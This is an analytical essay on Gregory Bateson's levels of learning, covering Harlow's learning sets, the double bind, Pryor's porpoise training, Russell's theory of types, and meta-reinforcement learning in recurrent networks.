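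Learners often use what Bateson called a context marker, a signal whose main function is to classify the situation, to tell which set of alternatives applies. A dog with long experience of a laboratory may recognize from the harness that a certain kind of experiment is about to begin. The handshake before a boxing match is another marker. People also use markers for the context of a context. The audience at *Hamlet* hears a man talk of suicide but doesn't telephone the police, because they know from the playbills, the seats and the curtain that they are watching a play.

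Bateson calls the way a learner divides the stream of events into such contexts "punctuation". Suppose that Ann speaks, Ben does something and Ann speaks again. Ann may be giving an order, which Ben obeys, and then rewarding him. Or she may be signalling weakness, which Ben responds to by helping, and then thanking him. In the first case Ann dominates Ben, and in the second she depends on him, yet an observer might record the same words both times. Bateson argues that the sequence gets its structure from how the two people divide it up, which depends largely on their earlier Learning II.

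Bateson's levels assume that contexts repeat. Without that assumption, the dog's second encounter with the buzzer could be described as a new situation, a buzzer that follows an earlier buzzer and meat, to which the dog's nervous system was always going to respond with saliva. Nothing in the dog would then need correcting, and all learning would be Learning 0. Bateson saw this problem and answered that animals themselves treat some situations as the same. That is plausible, but it leaves some cases unclear. When a practised monkey switches from the cube to the funnel on Trial 2, this is Learning I if Trial 2 counts as a repetition of Trial 1, but Learning 0 if the result of Trial 1 counts as part of a new situation. The essay gives no test for choosing between these descriptions.

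### What Harlow's learning sets leave out

Bateson lists four kinds of experiment that demonstrate Learning II: rote learning, Harlow's learning sets, repeated reversals, and experimental neurosis, a form of breakdown in laboratory animals. He calls learning sets "a rather special case" but doesn't fully explain why. He does note that in all of Harlow's problems a correct choice brought food, and that within each problem the clues had the same logic. An animal that forms a learning set thus gets better at one form of problem while the relation between action and reward stays fixed. Learning II also covers what an animal learns about that relation, such as whether its actions make any difference.

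Learning II also covers changes that make learning slower. In a Pavlovian experiment, the meat follows the buzzer whatever the dog does, while in an instrumental one, the reward comes only if the animal responds correctly. An animal with long experience of Pavlovian experiments may expect that its actions won't affect the reward in other situations either. In an instrumental experiment, it might then never try enough different actions to find the one that is rewarded. Bateson counts this as Learning II because the earlier experience has changed how the animal learns. Rumbaugh and colleagues' squirrel monkeys fit this description well, since they were rewarded regardless of their choices and were then slow to form a learning set. The rise in Trial 2 accuracy measures Learning II only when the learner's expectations are right.

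Bateson then turns to human character. He thinks that words such as "fatalistic", "dependent" and "bold" describe the results of Learning II and can be defined by the kind of experience that would produce them. A fatalistic person behaves like someone who has spent years in a Pavlovian experiment, watching for signs of what is coming without trying to change it. In 1942 he had applied this idea to whole cultures, describing the Trobriand Islanders as partly Pavlovian and the Balinese as people who learn to find routine sequences satisfying in themselves. These descriptions illustrate the theory but are poor evidence for it. Visser notes that Bateson generally used data to illustrate his concepts, not to prove them.

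Such character forms as a by-product. Bateson's example is a planner who trains children to spy on their parents for the sake of a better society. The children learn to spy, but the experience also shapes their attitude to authority, which may later ruin the plan. Bateson contrasts them with a hammer, which is not affected when someone uses its handle as a lever. Harlow's monkeys also acquired their learning sets as a by-product, since each raisin rewarded only the choice of a particular object. But Harlow designed the series to produce this result, whereas Bateson was concerned with people who don't notice what else they are teaching.

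Bateson claims that Learning II confirms itself and is therefore "almost ineradicable". Someone who believes in trial and error responds to failure by trying something else, so failure never counts against the belief. Similarly, a magician whose spell fails keeps his magical view of events. People's expectations also shape the situations they meet, as when a man who expects hostility behaves in a way that provokes it.

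The laboratory evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Harlow's monkeys mastered position problems after they had learned to go by objects. Their expectations didn't affect where the raisin was, so they could find out when they were wrong and correct their errors. Self-confirmation is more likely where other people react to the learner, or where an expectation prevents the behavior that would refute it, as when an animal has stopped trying and so can't discover that trying now works.

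Bateson had a second explanation for rigid habits, which doesn't need self-confirmation. A habit saves effort because the learner doesn't re-examine the assumptions behind it each time. This works best for assumptions that are always true. Humans can breathe by reflex because there is nearly always air around the nose. A porpoise has air around its blowhole only some of the time, so it has to control its breathing more flexibly. On this explanation, habits should be harder to change the more constant the learner's world has been.

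### The double bind

If people learn what to expect from a relationship, a relationship could also teach them contradictory things. In a 1954 letter that Visser quotes, Bateson imagined an organism that is punished after a failure and then "learns that it must not learn that punishment follows failure". Visser's example is a mother who punishes her child for yelling and then for having learned to expect punishment, so the child is in the wrong either way.

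Bateson, Don Jackson, Jay Haley and John Weakland developed this into the theory of the double bind, which they published in 1956. Visser lists four conditions for a double bind. The relationship must be intense and matter greatly to at least one of the people in it, such as a child. One message, usually in words, must regularly conflict with another, usually in tone or gesture, and the child must face punishment or a threat for disobeying either. The child must be unable to leave or to comment on the contradiction. The pattern must also last. Bateson believed that long exposure to it could contribute to schizophrenia.

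Bateson pointed to experimental neurosis as a laboratory parallel. An experimenter trains an animal to tell a circle from an ellipse, then makes the two shapes more and more alike until the animal can't distinguish them and becomes severely disturbed. According to Bateson, this doesn't happen to an untrained animal that faces unpredictable signals from the start, or to a trained animal away from the harness and smells of the laboratory. He concluded that the animal suffers because its surroundings still signal a problem of discrimination when it can only guess. This is a good argument that earlier learning contributes to the breakdown, but it isn't evidence about families.

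The theory of schizophrenia has much weaker support. Visser reports no experiment that confirmed it, and says that Bateson had little interest in experiments with schizophrenic families. A 1976 survey that Visser cites is titled "Researching the Unresearchable", which suggests that others found the theory hard to test. Bateson made it harder to test in 1969, when he admitted numerous errors in the original paper, denied that anyone could count double binds, and accepted that genes must also play a part. He added that nothing in the theory determines whether a person becomes a schizophrenic, a clown or a poet. None of these outcomes can therefore refute the theory, and the claim that double binds help to cause schizophrenia remains unproven.

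### The porpoise that had to do something new

Bateson's favorite evidence that contradictory training can lead to something better came from Sea Life Park in Hawaii, where he moved in 1964. The trainers, under Karen Pryor, wanted to show audiences how they began to teach a rough-toothed dolphin, which they called a porpoise. In each show they waited for a dolphin named Malia to do something conspicuous, then blew a whistle and gave her a fish. They needed a new behavior each time to demonstrate new learning, so they did not reward what had earned a fish in the previous show. After 14 shows in three days, Visser reports, the trainers were running out of behaviors to reward. Then Malia began to produce new ones. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) describes how she rolled onto her back and coasted across the tank with her tail in the air.

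Bateson urged Pryor to repeat this as an experiment. Pryor and two students, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly, did so with Hou, a young female with no experimental experience, and published the results in 1969. Three observers followed each of the 32 sessions, one through the tank's glass wall, and the team transcribed events in 15-second intervals. In Pryor's words, which Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote, the dolphins had to learn that "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable".

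Hou was slow to learn it. She would begin a session with whatever had earned a fish before and, when that earned nothing, fall into a fixed routine of leaping and circling. Pryor and Chase quote a record of her going through one such routine 25 times in 12.5 minutes without a break, then stopping and laying her head on the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet. The trainer rewarded that. To keep her going, the trainers also departed from the plan by sometimes teaching her a behavior step by step. Guddemi (2023) notes that they also gave her some fish without the whistle, just to preserve the relationship. Bateson emphasized these unearned fish, which he took as a sign of how painful it was for the animal to be constantly in the wrong.

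The change was sudden. As soon as the trainer appeared, Hou started making twisting leaps, and she performed a new mid-air roll 44 times. She also did three other things the team had not seen her do: an upside-down tail slap, a sideways tail swipe and a spin in the air. Bateson dates this to the 15th session and Visser to the 16th. Pryor and Chase give the 16th day, probably by mistake, since there were two or three sessions a day. Bateson also wrote that four of Hou's acts were new to the species, but Pryor and Chase say that Hou stayed within the normal range for her species and that only Malia went beyond it.

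Hou's training had changed how she tried to get fish, so the result fits the definition of Learning II. It is less clear that she had grasped the rule, because an animal that knew only new acts earned fish should have dropped the old ones, and Hou mixed some of them in with her new leaps. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that the original report leaves doubt about whether the trainers reinforced novelty itself. A simpler explanation may be that animals generally vary their behavior more when a reward stops coming, and Hou's old acts kept losing their reward. The burst began before anything had gone unrewarded that day, which somewhat favors a learned expectation, though it may also have been a lasting effect of earlier frustration. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have needed another dolphin that got fish as often as Hou did, regardless of what it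 did.

Later work makes it more credible that reward can encourage variety. *Operant Variability*, a review of such experiments, concludes that animals vary or repeat their behavior predictably, depending on which earns more reward. In a 1997 experiment that Pryor and Chase describe, budgerigars got food only for calls that differed enough from up to three previous ones, and they did this by altering and recombining existing calls. In *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative*, 12 bottlenose dolphins earned rewards for showing different behaviors in response to a hand gesture. They differed widely in how many behaviors they produced, and several invented new ones. The gesture is a context marker in Bateson's sense because it signals the kind of exercise without specifying a particular act.

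Bateson's description of the porpoise is hard to fit into his levels. He wrote that she had learned to deal with "the context of contexts", but his essay assigns learning about contexts of contexts to Learning III, which he thought mammals other than humans probably couldn't reach. The simplest solution is to call finding out which act earns fish in a single session Learning I, and getting better at finding out over many sessions Learning II. But if a single session already teaches the animal how whistle, fish and trainer go together, that could be called Learning II and the later improvement Learning III.

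### How much evidence there is for Learning III

Bateson acknowledged that he was speculating about Learning III. It would loosen the habits that make up a person's character, so that the self would no longer organize experience in the same way. He thought attempting it was dangerous and that some people who tried became psychotic. He also distinguished it from replacing one habit with another. A patient who gives up fatalism for self-reliance has changed the content of Learning II. Learning III would mean that the patient had become better at making such changes, just as an animal shows Learning II only if it gets faster from one reversal to the next.

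This distinction undermines most of his evidence. He mentions psychotherapy, religious conversion and Zen training, which sometimes change people profoundly. But a single conversion is only one replacement and can't show that the next would come more easily. Showing that would require following the same people through several such changes, and Bateson cites no study that did so.

An experiment with animals is easier to imagine. A monkey could learn one class of problem until it had a learning set, then a second class, a third and so on. If it formed each set faster than the last, and the classes shared no logic that would explain this, its Learning II would have improved. Harlow's monkeys with object and position problems had only two classes to learn, too few to show whether they were forming sets faster and faster.

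## Whether Bateson's levels are logical types

Bateson took the order of his levels from logic rather than from experiments like Harlow's, because he thought a change in how an animal learns differs from ordinary learning as a class differs from its members. If he was right, anyone who confuses two levels makes a logical mistake, and the levels are more than a convenient way of sorting experiments.

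### Russell's paradox

It seems obvious that any clear condition picks out a class. Being a teaspoon, for instance, picks out the class of teaspoons. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that this can't be true in general. Russell (1918), in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, begins with the fact that ordinary classes are not members of themselves, since the class of teaspoons is not a teaspoon. The class of everything that isn't a teaspoon looks like an exception, because it isn't a teaspoon either and so seems to belong to itself. Now put all the classes that are not members of themselves into one class, *R*. If *R* is a member of itself, it fails the condition for being in *R*, so it is not a member. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is one:

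*R* ∈ *R* if and only if *R* ∉ *R*

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege about the paradox in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was in press. Frege hastily added an appendix in response.

A well-known puzzle has the same form. A village barber shaves all the villagers who don't shave themselves, and nobody else. Asking whether he shaves himself leads to a contradiction, so no such barber can exist. Russell thought the paradox about classes needed a more drastic answer, namely that the question of whether a class is a member of itself is "just a noise without meaning". His theory of types puts individual things at the bottom, then classes of things, then classes of those classes, and so on. A class can have members only from the type below it, so nobody can state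 the condition that defines *R*.

Russell also argued from counting. Three things form eight classes, including the class with no members and the class with all three. If classes were things in the same sense as their members, a world with three things would contain at least eleven. Russell recalls a Chinese philosopher who said that a dun cow and a bay horse make three things, because the pair is itself a thing.

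### What Bateson took from logic

Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, states the theory of types as a family of rules. No class is a member of itself, and a name is not the thing it names. He compares confusing levels to eating the menu card instead of the dinner. This example illustrates the distinction between a name and the thing it names, not the one between a class and its members, since a dinner is not a member of its name.

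The parallel with classes works best for reversal learning. An animal learns one reversal over a set of trials, and an experimenter has to compare several such sets to tell whether it is getting better at reversals. Bateson calls the parallel with Russell's class and class of classes "direct", which is right as a description of the evidence. Harlow needed a long series of problems because a single problem can't show that a monkey is learning faster than before. But the process in the monkey is not a class of trials, just as a rising fever is not a class of temperature readings, even though a doctor needs several readings to detect it.

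Bateson's most interesting argument is that the laws of reinforcement, which hold for single acts, don't hold for exploration, because exploration is a class of acts. A rat that gets hurt investigating a strange object learns to avoid that object, but it doesn't stop exploring, because finding out which objects are dangerous is the point of exploring.

Bateson's observation is plausible, but his explanation is doubtful. Animals vary their behavior more when variety earns a reward, so reward can apparently strengthen a whole category of acts. Such results can't refute Bateson, because he says that if the laws did hold for exploration, it would be an item of behavior and not a category. But this means an experimenter can't use the distinction to predict which kinds of behavior a reward will affect. Bateson also concedes in a footnote that the same words can be true of a class and its members.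 For example, particles of water move, and so does the wave, which he treats as a class of their movements.

He also drew a stronger conclusion, that no account of phenomena at one level can explain phenomena at a higher one. His example was Clark Hull's mathematical model, which described how people memorize a list but not how they improve from session to session. Hull put the curves for that improvement in an appendix. But one model's limits don't show that every model must share them. Medin's simulated monkey only adjusted its expectations one trial at a time, yet it got better across problems. A process described entirely at the level of single trials can therefore produce learning to learn.

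### Causes and mixed levels

Bateson also compared his levels to position, velocity and acceleration in Newton's physics. This comparison fits his definitions better than logical types do, because each level of learning is a change in the one below. But an acceleration is not a higher logical type than a velocity, since it does not have velocities as its members. No rule keeps a quantity apart from its rate of change either, and the two can even be numerically equal at every moment, as they are when a quantity grows as e^t.

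A class, such as the class of teaspoons, also has no effect on its members, whereas Learning II changes how Learning I proceeds. Learning I affects Learning II too, because a monkey forms its learning set by working on single problems.

Russell's rule also excludes certain expressions as meaningless, whereas learners and speakers mix levels all the time. When a monkey finds a raisin under the funnel, it learns something about the funnel and may also become slightly more inclined to choose by object in general, so one event can affect two levels. A process can even work on itself, as when someone uses trial and error to find a better way of doing trial and error.

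Bateson and his colleagues accepted this in their 1956 paper on the double bind, writing that in real communication people "continually and inevitably" breach the gap between a class and its members. Jack Pitt quotes the paper in *Russell and recent psychology* and gives the example of parents who find their child too dependent and tell him, "Don't be so obedient!" The child can obey only by disobeying. He could ignore a meaningless noise, but he understands the order well enough to be troubled by it. Pitt adds that the psychologists who used Russell's ideas claimed an analogy, not a strict parallel.

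Bateson himself called the analogy "partial but important" and said where it breaks down. Logic has no time in it, but a computer with a paradox in its program goes through its steps one after another, so it alternates between the two answers. He also doubted that the theory applies to analogue signals, which vary by degrees, such as the briskness in its master's movements by which a dog can tell that a walk is coming. Purely analogue communication has no signal for "not", so it can't produce a paradox.

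Bateson's last reservation is the most damaging. The essay depends on the claim that Learning II is related to Learning I as Learning I is related to Learning 0. This claim is about all three levels, so it belongs to none of them. Bateson admitted that he had repeatedly stepped off his ladder of levels to describe it, and concluded that the ladder must have branches. He also intended higher levels to explain lower ones "and vice versa", which is hard to reconcile with what he said about Hull.

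Tosey (2006), in *Bateson's Levels Of Learning*, finds the ladder misleading and prefers a picture of nested loops. The loops run at the same time and influence each other, and an outer loop is not better than an inner one. For example, a child may learn a way of dealing with a parent that helps at the time, then carry it into adult life, where it does harm. Tosey also notes that talking about Learning II is not necessarily Learning III. A statement about Learning II would belong to the next logical type, yet people make such statements easily, while Bateson thought Learning III rare and dangerous.

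Tosey's loops describe learners better than a ladder does. He still calls them a hierarchy of logical types, but the loops affect each other causally, and Russell's types do not. Tosey quotes the educational theorist Eric Bredo, who credits Bateson with seeing that "good logic may be bad natural science", which seems to apply to Bateson's own use of Russell.

Some critics objected to the logic itself. Pitt reports that the psychiatrist R. D. Laing doubted whether this version of the theory of types was still viable. Bateson could answer this objection, because he mostly needs the distinction between a class and its members, which other theories of classes also provide. The objection that learning doesn't have this structure is harder for him to answer.

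### The levels as functions

The levels can be defined more cleanly as functions. A function takes an input and returns an output, which may itself be a function. Let *s* be what the monkey sees on the tray, *h* the record of the present problem so far, and *k* the record of all earlier problems.

| Level | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning 0 | *s* | A response | Offered the funnel and the cube, take the funnel |
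| Learning I | *h* | A Learning 0 map | If the funnel had the raisin, "take the funnel"; if it was empty, "take the cube" |
| Learning II | *k* | A Learning I procedure | After no problems, "take the left one whatever happens"; after several hundred, win-stay, lose-shift |

The example is a simplification, since real beginners do learn a little within a problem. By these definitions, a monkey shows Learning I if its choices depend on *h*, and Learning II if the way they depend on *h* changes with *k*.

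This version removes the difficulty about causes. Win-stay, lose-shift is the output of Learning II, not a member of it, and a longer record can lead to a different output. The definition also covers harmful changes, such as the one in Rumbaugh's squirrel monkeys, whose record led to a poor procedure for ordinary problems.

Bateson's levels also keep part of Russell's separation. A Learning I procedure takes records of trials as input, so it can't take itself. Frege had a similar safeguard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* explains that his first-level concepts are functions that take objects and his second-level concepts take those functions, so no concept can take itself. But Frege's higher functions take lower ones as inputs, whereas Bateson's only return them as outputs, so Bateson's levels can collapse into one.

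### One map from the whole history

Take a function that receives 3 and returns the function "add 3". Give 5 to that second function and the answer is 8. A single function that receives both 3 and 5 and returns 8 does the same job. One can always combine functions in this way, and doing it twice reduces the three levels to one:

Learning II(*k*)(*h*)(*s*) = *F*(*k*, *h*, *s*)

*F* takes everything that has happened to the monkey, together with what it now sees, and returns a response. *F* itself never changes. The monkey is then at Learning 0, with its whole life so far as the stimulus. Suppose that it took the funnel on Trial 1, and that on Trial 2 the cube is on the left and the funnel on the right:

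| Earlier problems | Under the funnel on Trial 1 | Choice on Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raisin | Cube |
| None | Nothing | Cube |
| Several hundred | Raisin | Funnel |
| Several hundred | Nothing | Cube |

Someone who believes in levels will say that training replaced a habit of going left, shown in the first two rows, with win-stay, lose-shift, shown in the last two, while others will say that the four rows are one fixed table.

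The description in levels and the flat table are equivalent, as counting the possible behaviours shows. The flat table covers eight situations, because there are two amounts of experience, two results on Trial 1 and two arrangements of the objects. With two choices in each situation, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible ways to behave. In the description in levels, two arrangements allow 2² = 4 Learning 0 maps, two results allow 4² = 16 Learning I procedures, and two amounts of experience allow 16² = 256 forms of Learning II. Each form of Learning II corresponds to exactly one version of the flat table, so records of choices alone can't show which description is correct.

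Russell's types don't collapse like this. A class of classes corresponds to a function that takes classes as inputs. Three things form eight classes, so there are too few things to represent each class by a different one.

A defender of Bateson might redefine Learning II as an operation that takes the old procedure and a finished problem and returns a new procedure. This definition is closer to Bateson's phrase "change in the process of Learning I", and the operation does take a function as an input. But if a monkey starts with a given procedure and the operation changes it after every problem, the resulting procedure depends only on the record of problems, so *F* can again replace the levels.

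Hierarchical Bayesian models can also make their predictions without the levels. Such a model has beliefs about a class of problems, beliefs about the present problem, and predictions about the next trial. After one of Harlow's problems, for example, the Bayesian learner's belief in the object rule was 0.57, which implied a 79% chance that the raisin in the second problem would stay under the same object on Trial 2. The starting assumptions give the same figure without calculating the 0.57. They assign a probability of 0.0175 to everything through Trial 1 of the second problem, and 0.01375 to the same events followed by the raisin staying under the same object on Trial 2. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.79.

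Bateson guarded against the collapse by assuming that contexts repeat. But he also allowed that John von Neumann's ideal player can stay at Learning 0 while responding to an opponent's tactics and strategy, which Bateson regarded as information of different logical types. So the logical type of the information a learner uses doesn't determine its level of learning.

### What would make a level real

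*F* describes behavior well, but no animal could store it as a list. Harlow's monkeys had about 3,800 trials each. Even if a record shows only whether the food was on the left or the right in each trial, there are 2³⁸⁰⁰ possible records, a number with more than a thousand digits. A monkey therefore has to keep a much smaller summary of its past. How it organizes that summary is a fact about the monkey and doesn't depend on the notation a psychologist uses.

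A level is more than a way of describing learning if the learner stores what it learned from earlier problems separately from what it learned from the present one. An experimenter could then change one store without changing the other. Different time scales are weaker evidence for distinct levels, because in Medin's simulation a single set of expectations produces both the slow change across problems and the fast change within one.

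The best test is whether damage can disable one level and spare the other. Suppose an injury stops Learning II in a monkey that has already formed a learning set for objects. The monkey should still solve new object problems by Trial 2, because it still has the procedure, but a long series of position problems should no longer make it faster at them. This would change many entries in *F* at once. Someone with only the table could record these changes afterwards but would need to know about the levels to predict them.

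A monkey that learned nothing within problems could not show a learning set, so a test of the opposite case would need an injury that erases recent answers but leaves the ability to learn new ones.

Harlow's infant monkeys come close to the first case, since they became good at single problems well before forming sets. However, forming a set may be harder, so general immaturity would affect it more. Ordinary forgetting resembles the second case, since monkeys forget a single answer much faster than the learning set. These results make two levels in monkeys plausible, but they don't rule out a single store in which well-practised things last longer.

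## Networks trained to learn: two loops of learning

An experimenter can stop Learning II in an artificial neural network without harming Learning I by no longer adjusting the weights, whereas doing the same in a monkey would require a very selective injury. If the network still improves within each new task, the improvement must come from its activity, because nothing else in it is changing.

### A distribution of tasks

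Meta-learning starts with a distribution of tasks, from which a program draws one task after another at random. In Harlow's case, each draw would supply two new objects and put the food under one of them. The learner spends one episode on each task. Its choices depend on θ, which it brings from earlier episodes, and on *h*, the record of the present one. The outer loop searches for the θ with the best average:

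score(θ) = average over tasks of the reward that the choices *f*(θ, *h*) earn

The score for θ covers the whole episode, including what the learner does after it has begun to learn the task. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, give a similar definition for networks that learn from examples. In their definition, the outer loop maximizes the probability of the right answer to a query, given a few demonstrations from the same task.

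When every episode has new objects, any θ that ignores *h* does no better than guessing, so an outer loop that raises the score will tend to find a θ that uses *h*. If there were only one task, the best θ could just contain the answer, such as "take the funnel". Irie and Lake think researchers have underestimated neural networks because ordinary training gives the networks no incentive to learn from a few examples and no practice at it.

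### What the outer loop sets

| What the outer loop sets | What changes within a task | Where the inner learning procedure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The weights | The programmer, who usually chooses gradient descent |
| An update rule | The weights | Training, which fills a slot the programmer made for it |
| The weights of a network with memory | The network's activity | Training |

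The best-known method for learning starting weights is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn and colleagues published in 2017. For each new task, the network takes one or a few ordinary steps of gradient descent on a handful of examples:

task weights = θ − (step size × slope of the loss on those examples)

The outer loop measures how well the task weights perform on further examples from the same task, then adjusts θ to improve that performance. The starting weights need not perform well on any task, as long as a few training steps can turn them into weights that do.

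An outer loop can also learn the update rule. A second network takes the slope and computes how far to move each weight, so the program no longer multiplies the slope by a fixed step size. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an optimizer like this in 2016, and in 2025 Oh and colleagues reported a reinforcement-learning rule that a machine had discovered.

A network with memory needs no weight changes within a task. Researchers have mostly used recurrent networks, which feed part of their activity back into themselves at the next step:

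(output, new memory) = *g*(θ, input, old memory)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the memory carries forward what the network retains of *h*. A common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), keeps its memory unchanged from step to step unless its gates add or erase something.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes how Hochreiter and colleagues trained such a network in 2001 on functions from a single family. At each step the network received a number *x* and the correct *y* for the previous step, and had to give the *y* that matched the new *x*. After training, it could learn a new function with its weights held constant. Wang and colleagues then replaced the correct answers with rewards. Duan and colleagues published a similar method, also in 2016, and called it RL², for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning".

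Only the recurrent design leaves the inner procedure entirely to training. MAML is programmed to use gradient descent. A learned optimizer gets its update rule from training, but a programmer wrote the loop that applies the rule. A recurrent network has no code for learning within an episode, so any such learning comes from an algorithm that was itself entirely learned.

These ideas are older than the networks that made them practical. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote a thesis on learning how to learn in 1987, and Bengio and colleagues published "Learning a synaptic learning rule" in 1991. In 1998 Thrun and Pratt published a book called *Learning to Learn*. Wang and colleagues take their definition of meta-learning from that book, which is that the learner improves faster, on average, in each new task than it did in past ones. This is very close to what Bateson called deutero-learning.

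### Harlow's task on a simulated screen

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) gave Harlow's task to recurrent networks. The network's input was a view of 84 by 84 pixels, its last action and the reward that followed. It could turn its view left or right or keep still. To begin a trial, it had to hold a cross in the center of the view, which earned 0.2 points. Two photographs then appeared, and the network chose one by turning until it was in the center. Choosing one photograph earned a point, and choosing the other lost a point. Otherwise the task followed Harlow's procedure, with a new pair after every six trials.

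A standard reinforcement-learning method adjusted the weights during training. For the test, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and used 1,000 photographs that were new to the networks. The successful networks scored at chance on Trial 1 and close to the ceiling from Trial 2 onward, much like Harlow's practised monkeys. The frozen weights could not have stored the answers, so whatever a network learned about a photograph had to be in its memory. An experimenter can also erase that memory without changing the weights, as the program does at the start of every episode. The two levels of learning are therefore stored separately here, partly because the designers built the network that way.

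The published curves make the networks look better than they were. Only 14 of the 50 networks reached maximal performance, and the curves average those 14, whereas Harlow's averages included all eight monkeys. After first rising above chance, a network took a median of 4,875 episodes to reach its best performance, about 14 times the 344 problems that Harlow gave each monkey. The real ratio is much larger if, as seems likely, this figure counts the episodes of only one of the 32 copies that ran in parallel. Wang and colleagues aligned the networks by their progress before averaging them, so the curves resemble Harlow's in shape but not in speed. However, the monkeys already knew how to look at things, while the networks scored nothing for much of their early training because they had not yet learned to face the screen.

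To rule out simpler strategies, Wang and colleagues also trained networks on a variant in which the wrong photograph was new on every trial, and the scores were the same. This is impressive because a network that chose wrongly on Trial 1 then had to pick the photograph it had passed over. Lockhart, Parks and Davenport's monkeys were at chance in that situation, though they had not trained for it. But the correct photograph in this variant is also the only familiar one, so a network could succeed by choosing whatever it has seen before. Wang and colleagues mention a harder version in the 2016 paper that rules out this strategy. One photograph came back on every trial beside a new one, and it was the correct choice in some episodes and the wrong choice in others. The same kind of network solved this too.

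Goudar and colleagues used another version in 2023. According to *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (2023), the objects appear one at a time, and the learner earns a reward for taking the right one and for ignoring the wrong one. This would be a good test of reasoning by elimination, because a learner that knows exactly one object is right can respond correctly to the second object the first time it appears.

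Even so, Harlow's task requires little of the inner loop. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) shows that a simplified version with two trials is identical to a standard memory task, in which the learner judges whether two stimuli separated by a delay are the same. Holding one item in memory and comparing it with another seems too simple to count as a learning algorithm.

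The networks that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 on bandit problems are a better case. A bandit problem offers several levers that give rewards at unknown rates, so the learner has to divide its choices between finding out about the levers and using the best one so far. With two levers and frozen weights, the best five networks from 100 training runs lost less reward over 100 choices than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, though more than the optimal method, Gittins indices. When the researchers withheld the reward from the networks' input, performance fell to chance.

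In another problem, the network could make only five choices among 11 levers. One lever paid 5 and nine paid 1. The last paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which lever paid 5. The trained network chose this last lever once and then went straight to the one that paid 5. Neither win-stay, lose-shift nor a simple tendency to repeat whatever had paid well could produce this behavior.

### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

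Wang and colleagues meant the 2018 simulations as a theory of the brain. Dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and on the standard account this signal slowly adjusts the connections between neurons. But activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also tracks recent choices, recent rewards and the changing value of the options. The brain thus seems to have two systems for learning from reward. In the theory, dopamine trains the prefrontal network over many tasks, and the network's activity then does the fast learning within each task.

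One of the simulations models an experiment in which monkeys looked at targets for juice. Only one of two targets gave juice at any time, and the two occasionally swapped roles. Once a monkey had found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before it had tried that one again. This is puzzling if dopamine reflects only what the monkey has experienced with each target. The same pattern appears in the simulation, where the reward prediction comes from the trained network, whose activity already reflects that the targets swap together.

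The theory can also explain experiments that seem to support the standard account. Stopper and colleagues blocked dopamine in rats when one lever delivered food, and the rats came to like that lever less. On the standard account, this happened because the missing signal changed connections in the rats' brains. But Wang and colleagues got similar behavior from a network with frozen weights by altering the prediction error it received as input. Since both accounts predict the result, it doesn't show which is correct.

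All this shows that the theory could be true. Wang and colleagues aimed for qualitative resemblance, and most of their simulations treated the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. They also made testable predictions. For example, interfering with dopamine during early training should prevent an animal from learning to learn.

In 2023, Hattori and colleagues reported more direct evidence from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, using a reversal task (summarized in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, 2023). Improvement across sessions relied on changes in the connections there, while learning within a session relied on recurrent activity in the same area. This is close to the separation needed to show that an animal really has two levels of learning. The study doesn't establish that dopamine drives the slow changes, and reversing a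 familiar choice may differ from learning about new objects.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (2022) presents a network that solves a simplified Harlow task by changing its own connections within each episode. Its Trial 2 accuracy could match that of a network whose connections stay fixed within an episode, so behavior alone could not have settled where the fast learning happens.

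### Why the inner loop tends to become Bayesian

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this kind of training should produce the best possible inner loop for the training tasks. A simple example with a bag of coins illustrates the argument.

Suppose that half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half only 10% of the time. In each episode, a network receives tosses of one coin and has to predict the next toss, but its input doesn't include which kind of coin it is. In 1,000 episodes, the first toss will be heads about 450 times with the first kind of coin and 50 times with the other. The input so far is the same in all 500 of these episodes, so the network has to make the same prediction in each. The next toss will be heads in 405 of the 450 and in 5 of the 50, which is 82% of the 500.

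The usual loss for predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. It is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the real frequency, so training pushes the prediction toward 82%. A Bayesian would say that after one head, the coin has a 90% chance of being the kind that favors heads, and would calculate

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

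Nobody has to program Bayes's rule or tell the network that there are two kinds of coin. The episodes that share a history already contain the possible tasks in the proportions that the rule would give. In general, the best prediction is

P(next | *h*) = sum over tasks of P(task | *h*) × P(next | task, *h*)

The argument also applies when the network makes choices, but training must then also improve the choices that produce the data. If training maximizes total reward, the best θ gives the optimal balance between exploring and using what is known.

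Ortega and colleagues also examined what such a network stores in memory. If all biases of a coin are equally likely, the ideal estimate of the probability of heads after *n* tosses is (heads so far + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Only the counts matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same memory state. They trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states, which formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of counts.

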